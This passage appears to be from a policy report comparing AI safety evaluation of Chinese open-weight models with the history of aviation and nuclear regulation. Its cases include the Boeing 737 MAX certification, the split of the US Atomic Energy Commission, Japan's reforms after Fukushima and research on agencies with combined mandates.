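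Evidence from the companies suggests a less dramatic dependence on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from Chinese models in most other uses almost at once. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) attributes the models' appeal to a combination of price, performance and flexibility that American developers had yet to match.

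Customers who pay nothing and can mostly leave at once aren't very dependent, although the one six-month case shows how that could change. Anysphere's case is more worrying because Cursor's customers didn't know which underlying model they were using, so they could not have looked up a safety test of it. Anysphere built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised it.

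Other analysts give the state a smaller role. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judge that government support has been substantial but may not last, and that it is not the only reason Chinese open-weight models have succeeded. They find companies trying various ways to make money from free models, with uncertain prospects. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. Any software company would want such a loop, with or without a national strategy.

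The subsidies and the new licences could reflect either state strategy or commercial pressure. A state planning for dependence would subsidise models first and tighten the licence terms later, but a start-up losing money would also give its product away and start charging later. Both explanations can be true, since a government can encourage what companies already want to do.

On either account, safety evaluations do little to sell Chinese models. The companies in the House investigation chose these models because they were cheap, capable and easy to adapt. If Chinese safety tests were an important sales tool, at least some of these buyers would probably have mentioned them, but the published accounts of the investigation give no sign that any did.

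The committees' 12 recommendations include systematic American evaluations of Chinese models and a national effort to build American open-weight models. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, with narrow exceptions. The first two ideas are reasonable separately, but a department that carried out both would have the same conflict of interest as Commerce.

Chinese commentators see the American scrutiny as protectionism. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts may well be right about the politics, but they were criticizing a congressional inquiry rather than CAISI's measurements.

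### Beijing proposes limits on its own exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot announced its cyber curbs eight days later, so it may have been preparing for the new rules as well as acting on principle.

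A government that cared only about spreading its models would not have proposed these controls. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when models stay on the developer's servers and are accessed over the internet. That distinction makes sense for security, since a developer can cut off a misbehaving customer but can't recall a downloaded file. It also favours the kind of access that developers can charge for.

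The draft also gives some support to the House committees. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. Companies that have already downloaded a model would keep it but might not get the next one.

To enforce the limits on cyber tools, officials would have to decide when a model is too good at writing malware to export, and they can't determine that from the tests for registering a chatbot. They would need capability tests closer to those of Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, and would have to attach the results to named models. Chinese safety evaluations would then directly block some exports.

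## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments have no settled system for accepting each other's AI tests. In aviation, they have relied on each other's safety certificates for decades, and American certificates have helped Boeing sell airliners all over the world. In theory, this reliance gives the certifying country a reason to be strict, because a regulator that approves dangerous aircraft will lose the trust of foreign buyers. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, tested that theory. They killed all 346 people on board.

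### A certificate that foreign authorities accept

A type certificate is an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft's design meets its safety rules. A company that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, which takes less work because the authority doesn't reassess parts the changes don't affect. In some cases the company can also follow older rules, such as when meeting the newest ones would be impractical.

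The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reviewed the MAX's flight controls. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the design rules for the MAX were a mix of rules from 1967, current rules and versions from the years between. The panel thought this approach worked for separate changes but not for the combined effect of many.

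Foreign authorities usually "validate" the first authority's work, checking some parts and accepting the rest (AviTrader, 2017). Under the agreement between the United States and the European Union, as shown in the FAA's reference copy, each side's authority takes initial applications only from companies in its own territory. Boeing therefore can't choose its first certifier. It applies to the FAA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides how much of the FAA's work to check again.

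In September 2017, six months after the FAA certified the MAX and before the crashes, the FAA and EASA revised their procedures so that each could accept more of the other's approvals without any technical review. According to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, the aim was to base acceptance on risk and drop the second review where possible.

An American certificate is an export asset because it spares Boeing from proving the same design safe in country after country. The MAX depended heavily on foreign customers. In 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air placed an order for 230 aircraft, 201 of them MAXs, worth $22 billion, then the largest in Boeing's history. The Malaysian airline Malindo Air carried the MAX's first paying passengers in May 2017, two months after the FAA certified the plane.

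### From "promoting" aviation to "encouraging" it

When Congress created the FAA in 1958, it gave the agency a dual mandate to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics blamed the dual mandate for the FAA's lax oversight of the airline. Later that year, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the highest priority. But the law still required the FAA to encourage and develop civil aeronautics, and the lawmakers who settled the final text wrote that they did not mean to change the agency's organisation or functions. Congress kept the FAA as a single agency, although it had separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion two decades earlier.

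The new wording may not have changed attitudes much. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report them. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation.

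The FAA also relies on manufacturers' own staff. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with the rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them access to expertise they don't have. The Federation of American Scientists argues for sharing AI experts within government because of a similar shortage.

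The panel doubted that Boeing's representatives got the close supervision that delegation needs. The FAA office responsible for them also had its own certification work, seemed short of staff, and had some engineers with limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

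### A small function that grew

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and placed differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down without a command from the pilots. It read the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air from only one of two sensors. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep climb, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again.

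Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early but gave it little emphasis. At a technical meeting in May 2012, Boeing mentioned the software in two lines across 482 slides and presented it as a minor modification that worked only at high speed (Insurance Journal (2020)). In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

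On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and with more force. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some people at the FAA knew that MCAS had been made stronger, including test pilots who flew the aircraft with it. But key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said nobody had told them, according to AIN's (2020) report on the inspector general's timeline. An FAA engineer who recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing told the inspector general that he had been unaware of its increased power (The Columbian).

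### Four seconds or ten

American safety rules require systems to be more reliable when their failure would do more harm. The chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one. For a "major" failure, the limit is about one in 100,000, and a single fault can be acceptable as the cause. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it.

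FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The assumed reaction time therefore largely determined whether the MAX needed a second sensor, much as an assumed token budget can determine whether an AI model looks dangerous.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about it, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules didn't require them to. Boeing also didn't redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after it made MCAS stronger. Another analysis, which also never reached the FAA, identified a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to matter,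 The Columbian reports.

In 2015 one Boeing representative asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 another raised concerns about its repeated activation. But the chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the House investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond to it. If that is true, what Boeing's own staff didn't know was as much of a problem as what the company concealed from the FAA.

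### A million dollars an aircraft

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Airlines that flew the previous 737 wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this customer alone.

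In a July 2014 press release, Boeing advertised that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course for the 737 MAX. The FAA had not yet decided this, and its officials were still questioning it. Two years later, the agency provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Boeing had expected it to take up to 16 hours.

In 2017, several foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions, which went beyond the FAA's minimum training requirement. Boeing's chief technical pilot argued strongly against the idea and talked at least one airline out of it. He told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". The FAA's decision made his argument easier, because an airline that wanted extra training had to explain why the FAA's minimum was not enough.

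Boeing also gave Lion Air a manual that described a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had known for a year that the alert didn't work on most MAXs, but neither the certificate nor the manual disclosed the fault, so a buyer couldn't correct for it.

### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing that cutting the power had saved the previous flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

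The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. Its staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but then removed it, so pilots and foreign authorities got instructions that didn't name the software. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

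The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, or roughly a 12% chance of a crash in any three months. The true figure for that winter was probably lower, since Boeing had delivered only a few hundred MAXs. Odds that low could make the decision seem reasonable, but it was a gamble, because even a few per cent is a large risk of killing an aircraft full of people.

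Three months after the estimate, on 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it anyway. Canada grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data, and the United States followed a few hours later.

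Safety may not have been the only reason for these decisions. China was in a trade war with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and the European Union is home to Airbus. But Singapore and Australia had no such rival to protect, and they also acted before the FAA, which was among the last regulators to ground the American-built aircraft.

### How much each cause explains

The most direct cause of the crashes was engineering error. The FAA's review of the MAX's return to service (FAA, 2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated nose-down commands as the second. A version of MCAS that compared both sensors would probably have prevented both accidents, whatever FAA staff believed about promoting aviation.

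The error was so hard to see because commercial pressure at Boeing gave staff a reason to call MCAS minor and keep it out of the manual. That pressure is different from a promotional culture at the regulator, although the two are easy to confuse. A company will usually want cheaper training, and a certifier exists partly to resist such pressure.

Delegation partly explains why the FAA failed to resist. The representatives who knew about the ten-second test worked at Boeing. But without delegation, FAA engineers would still have relied on documents that Boeing hadn't updated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that heavy delegation isn't unsafe in itself if the regulator stays engaged, and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached a similar view in 2021. It found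 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS, and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough.

The hardest question is how much to blame on a promotional culture at the FAA. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote of "regulatory capture", meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. Their clearest example concerns another aircraft, the 787, where FAA managers overruled their own experts on lightning protection. On the MAX, the agency accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical and too expensive. Neither case shows that anyone at the FAA knowingly approved a dangerous MCAS to help Boeing, and the officials who approved it mostly didn't know what it could do.

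A promotional culture may have had more influence after the first crash, when the FAA had its own estimate of the danger but let the fleet keep flying. The agency said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. The charge of regulatory capture is hard to dismiss as partisan, because the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, later found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests even during recertification.

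In comments on the inspector general's timeline, the FAA conceded that poor communication with Boeing and within the agency had left it with an incomplete understanding of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Its acting head had told Congress in 2019 that MCAS should have counted as a safety-critical system. Republican leaders of the House committee, quoted by AJOT, similarly said that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that now needed review.

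Boeing at first defended the design, writing to the FAA in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, that adding MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Two years later, in a settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud. In response to the inspector general's 2021 report, Boeing pointed to its cooperation and to "meaningful improvements across our company" (The Columbian).

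On this evidence, a bad design and Boeing's wish to avoid training costs probably explain more of the original failure than any desire at the FAA to promote American aircraft. But the FAA had set up its work to rely on Boeing to point out its own mistakes, which suited an agency that saw the industry as a partner.

### What happened to the FAA's credibility

Aviation authorities around the world accepted the MAX without exposing the fault, and in 2017 EASA and the FAA agreed to trust each other more. The evidence that could have changed their minds was in Boeing's files. Authorities kept that trust even after the first crash, and none of them grounded the MAX in the 19 weeks before the second.

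By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, more than 45 times the most it could have owed Southwest for simulator training. Even a larger penalty would hardly have deterred the people who played down MCAS, because they didn't expect it to bring down an aircraft. Recognition penalised a visible failure but did not reward the careful testing that would have prevented it.

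The FAA also lost standing. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation authorities. EASA insisted on reviewing the redesigned aircraft itself and sent its own pilots to fly it. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, after it had been grounded for 20 months, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Unlike the FAA, EASA and Canada let pilots disable a distracting stall warning if it went off falsely. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

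EASA could impose conditions because it had the legal power to ban the MAX from European airspace, and Boeing needed the European market. UK AISI has no comparable power over American AI models. If it found a serious flaw in one, it could publish a warning, but it could not stop the developer from selling the model in Britain.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Three of its provisions address things that went wrong with MCAS. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. It gives the FAA a say over which company employees may represent the agency. It also limits the delegation of certification work on critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

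Another provision barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10, one of two versions still awaiting approval, and Congress exempted both versions on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, which allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a variation on a design from the 1960s.

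### Recognition as a bargaining chip

By 2025 regulators were again quickly accepting each other's certifications, at least for business jets. The FAA and EASA both certified the Gulfstream G800, an American aircraft, in April of that year. Canada certified Bombardier's Global 8000 in November, followed by the FAA about a month later and EASA on 23 January 2026, according to Air Data News. In an agreement on how to validate smaller aircraft, the FAA and EASA called each other "competent and mature authorities" and promised to concentrate their checks on novel and riskier designs. They renewed their commitment to "collaboration, transparency, and trust" at a conference in June 2026, AIN (2026) reported.

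The newer threat to the system came from trade policy. On 29 January 2026, President Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four Gulfstream models and declared that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Canadian-made aircraft, in a post quoted in TRT World's *Trump moves to decertify Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream row* (2026). There were 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft on the American register. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*, it was doubtful that the FAA could lawfully revoke certificates for this reason. A White House official later said the threat applied only to future deliveries.

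John Gradek, an aviation expert at McGill University, told Travel Tomorrow that Canada had already certified two of the four models and was entitled to review the others on their merits. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reports that Canada's transport minister said he didn't interfere in certification. Canada approved the last two models on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. This let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). The Canadian engineers may simply have finished their work, but airlines and passengers can't tell whether that or the threat led to the approval.

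The dispute continued even after approval. In September, after trade talks between the US and Canada had broken down, Trump threatened to stop American sales of Bombardier jets (One News Page's *Trump threatens to stop sale of Canadian Bombardier jets in US* (2026)). He claimed Canada had held up Gulfstream for ten years to help its own manufacturer, which The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) called misleading. The FAA had certified Bombardier's newest jet only nine months earlier, and the reports of the threat mention no new safety problem with it.

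## Nuclear regulators that also promoted nuclear power

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety for twenty years, though it left both jobs with one agency for aviation. Japan made a similar change to its nuclear regulation after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The two countries provide the best available test of whether separating the jobs makes regulators judge safety more honestly.

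### Selling reactors and judging them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote the new industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. They wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, which might benefit from looking better than the AEC, but their account is fairly generous to the AEC.

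The United States had enough electricity in 1954, but its leaders feared losing what Commissioner Thomas Murray called a "nuclear power race". They worried that if the Soviet Union won, countries that needed energy would drift towards it. President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the AEC became in part an export agency. It shipped a working research reactor to a conference in Geneva in 1955 and then sold it to Switzerland. It also supplied the enriched uranium that American-designed reactors needed. American manufacturers welcomed the foreign customers, who often needed new sources of power sooner than Americans did.

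AEC officials cared about safety, if only because a bad accident could have destroyed the industry. But they worried more about strict rules. One commissioner feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The first serious conflict came in 1956, when a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' report and granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One of the three commissioners who voted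 for the permit said that waiting for proper assurance might delay "a very important program".

Some of the reactor's fuel did melt in 1966, though little radiation escaped. A loose metal plate had blocked the coolant. The builders had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure the advisers wanted, so the accident doesn't quite vindicate the advisers.

After the dispute over the permit, Congress considered splitting the AEC. Congressional staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting experts. Congress instead required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish its advisers' reports.

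### Emergency cooling and the hearings of 1972

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The failure cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to predict that real systems would work, though it did not prove that those systems would fail, because the apparatus differed in important ways from a real reactor.

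Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support its breeder programme. In June 1971 it published interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria forced some plants to run at lower power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety work, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

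The AEC agreed to public hearings, which opened in January 1972 and lasted 135 days spread over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The AEC's own employees made up the board that heard the evidence.

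The hearings exposed disagreements the AEC had kept private. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who worked on emergency cooling for the regulatory staff, had advised against the interim criteria because they thought nobody could yet predict the system's performance well enough to license plants. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, also had doubts. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria. The AEC refused to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power in the meantime, and a federal appeals court upheld that refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

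Later tests in a small nuclear reactor in Idaho, starting in 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations predicted, and regulators relaxed the rule in 1988. The AEC was probably right that its reactors were not fundamentally flawed. But it had hidden a bad test result before it knew this, and after that the public had little reason to believe its good results.

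### What the split of 1974 changed

The AEC began to reform before Congress changed the law. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and would not fight the industry's political and commercial battles. But public trust did not recover, and the 1973 oil crisis led people who wanted more reactors to support splitting the agency. Nixon asked for a separate licensing agency partly because he thought it would work faster.

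*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law to 11 October 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for nuclear development to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC opened in January 1975 with much the same staff, rules and licensing work as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory branch. The main difference was that nobody with a duty to develop nuclear power could overrule the NRC's safety decisions.

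Critics thought the old attitudes had survived. Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer, resigned in 1976 and said publicly that the agency was ignoring safety problems. About half of a reactor core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the presidential commission on the accident also found signs that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

The NRC's handling of a study it inherited from the AEC gives a mixed picture of its independence. The AEC had commissioned the study to estimate the chance of a severe accident. Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club said the draft seriously underestimated the hazards. The NRC released the final version in October 1975, with a summary that ranked nuclear power as a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures and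 air crashes. It took more than three years, until January 1979, to withdraw its full endorsement of that summary, though an agency still promoting reactors might never have done so.

Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, happened four years after the split, but it is weak evidence against separation. It was a single accident, and the plant's design and construction permit dated from the AEC's time. The NRC's own failing was that nobody had put together the reports of similar malfunctions at other plants. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and set up an office to study operating data. Because the accident prompted these reforms, they are not strong evidence of the split's effects.

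### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power at home and helped Japanese companies sell reactors abroad. In October 2010, five months before the Fukushima accident, Japan secured an agreement to build two reactors in Vietnam, but Vietnam later cancelled the project. NISA sometimes did promotional work itself. In 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that, before a public meeting in 2007, NISA had asked it to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions.

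The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had helped cause it. TEPCO and the regulator NISA had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cause a total loss of power, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s another safety body had asked the power companies to help it explain why regulations need not cover a long loss of power at a plant.

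The commission blamed NISA's position in the government, but it also found that the power companies knew much more than their regulators and had used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. A regulator in another ministry could have had the same weakness, and the commission warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough.

Japanese officials first planned to move nuclear safety to the Environment Ministry. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of regulators with several missions, describes this version of the reform. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The law also restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, although most of the first employees came from the old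 safety bodies.

The new authority has been stricter. It applied its 2013 standards to existing reactors, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor, Tsuruga 2, for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This is the strongest before-and-after evidence in either country for separating regulation from promotion, but Fukushima itself would have made almost any regulator stricter, whether or not it was separate.

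### An American certificate for a Korean reactor

South Korea's nuclear exporters sought certification from a regulator that had no stake in their sales. In December 2009, a group led by the state-controlled Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four APR1400 reactors in the United Arab Emirates. No APR1400 was operating at the time. The Emirates' new regulator, headed by a former senior official of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviewed the design itself and also drew on South Korea's review.

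KEPCO and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power applied for American design certification in 2013, almost four years after the sale. The NRC sent the application back as incomplete. The companies reapplied in December 2014, and the NRC approved the design in 2018 and certified it in 2019. An American utility could then have proposed an APR1400 without reopening most questions about its design, but none has built one.

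The companies presented the certificate to customers elsewhere as proof that the APR1400 met American safety standards, and pointed out that no other foreign company's design had passed. The certificate was persuasive because the NRC had nothing to gain from a Korean export, which might even take business from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. The NRC had also shown that it would turn down a poor application.

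A Korean certificate would have been less convincing. In 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety test results for cables in Korean reactors, and workers had to replace cables in the first two APR1400s, which were then under construction. The American certificate doesn't rule out another forgery, because it covers the design and not the parts that suppliers deliver.

The certificate's commercial value is also easy to exaggerate. It came ten years too late to help win the Emirates contract. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power's next big reactor sale, to the Czech Republic in 2025, was for a smaller design that the NRC had not certified.

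### Is the mandate to blame?

Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies, because a handful of accidents can't show whether combined mandates cause failure. He used scores from the White House budget office, which rated more than a thousand government programmes between 2002 and 2008 on whether they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with some other job averaged 47.9 out of 100, against 56.9 for the rest. The 9-point gap has a wide margin of error, from roughly 2 to 16 points, but it remained after he accounted for agencies' funding and political leanings.

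Agencies that combine regulation with other jobs perform worse, and staff confusion about which of their conflicting goals to pursue seems to be only a small part of the reason, though it is the usual explanation. Carrigan tested this explanation with surveys of federal employees. In the combined agencies, 29% strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% both in agencies that did not regulate and in those that only regulated. Accounting for this difference removed only about a seventh of the gap in performance.

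Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected payments from them and regulated their drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, politicians blamed this combination and broke up the agency. But its revenue office was in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf of Mexico, and Carrigan found little sign that the office had influenced the drilling inspectors. Congress had a clearer influence. It held more than 20 hearings with regulation as a main subject during the agency's first 13 years, and only one in the next 15. Meanwhile, presidents and Congress pressed for more drilling, and a separate regulator would have faced the same pressure.

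He also found that separation has drawbacks. Before 1982, two agencies shared management of offshore drilling. They duplicated some work, neglected other work and fought over jurisdiction. Leasing, evaluation and safety staff needed the same geological knowledge, and splitting them between agencies makes that knowledge harder to share.

This is a useful corrective, but the scores measure whether a programme met its goals, not how safe it was, so a regulator with undemanding goals could score well. Many of the 38 agencies also had second roles unrelated to promotion. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan narrowed the claim, finding that agencies struggled most when a programme required them to support and restrain the same target. That describes the AEC and NISA well, and partly describes CAISI, although CAISI has no power to restrain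 anyone.

### Pressing the NRC to count the benefits

The United States has recently moved some way back towards a combined mandate. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the agency announced a new mission statement, under which it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC 2025). The old statement used the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson stressed that Congress had said the change did not affect the agency's independence. President Trump removed Hanson from the commission in June 2025.

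Three weeks before that, Trump had signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he faults the NRC for guarding against remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", the job Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974. The order requires the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In the order, Trump also promises "lasting American dominance in the global nuclear energy market". He signed three other nuclear orders the same day, and the set also covered reactor exports (Cothron, 2025, *President Trump's Nuclear Energy Executive Orders*).

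The order has a reasonable argument behind it. If caution about reactors keeps coal plants open, people die from the pollution, and a regulator that counts only nuclear risks will miss those deaths. The order's historical evidence is weaker. It contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the few authorised since, but Walker and Wellock record that utilities ordered no new plants between 1978 and 1986. The NRC could hardly authorise reactors that utilities had not ordered, and in the 1980s it gave full-power licences to more than 40 whose construction had started earlier.

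Weighing benefits changes how much risk a regulator accepts, but it doesn't necessarily change the estimate of the risk. The order could also affect that estimate. It directs the NRC to reconsider its assumption that harm from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold, on the grounds that this model lacks a sound scientific basis.

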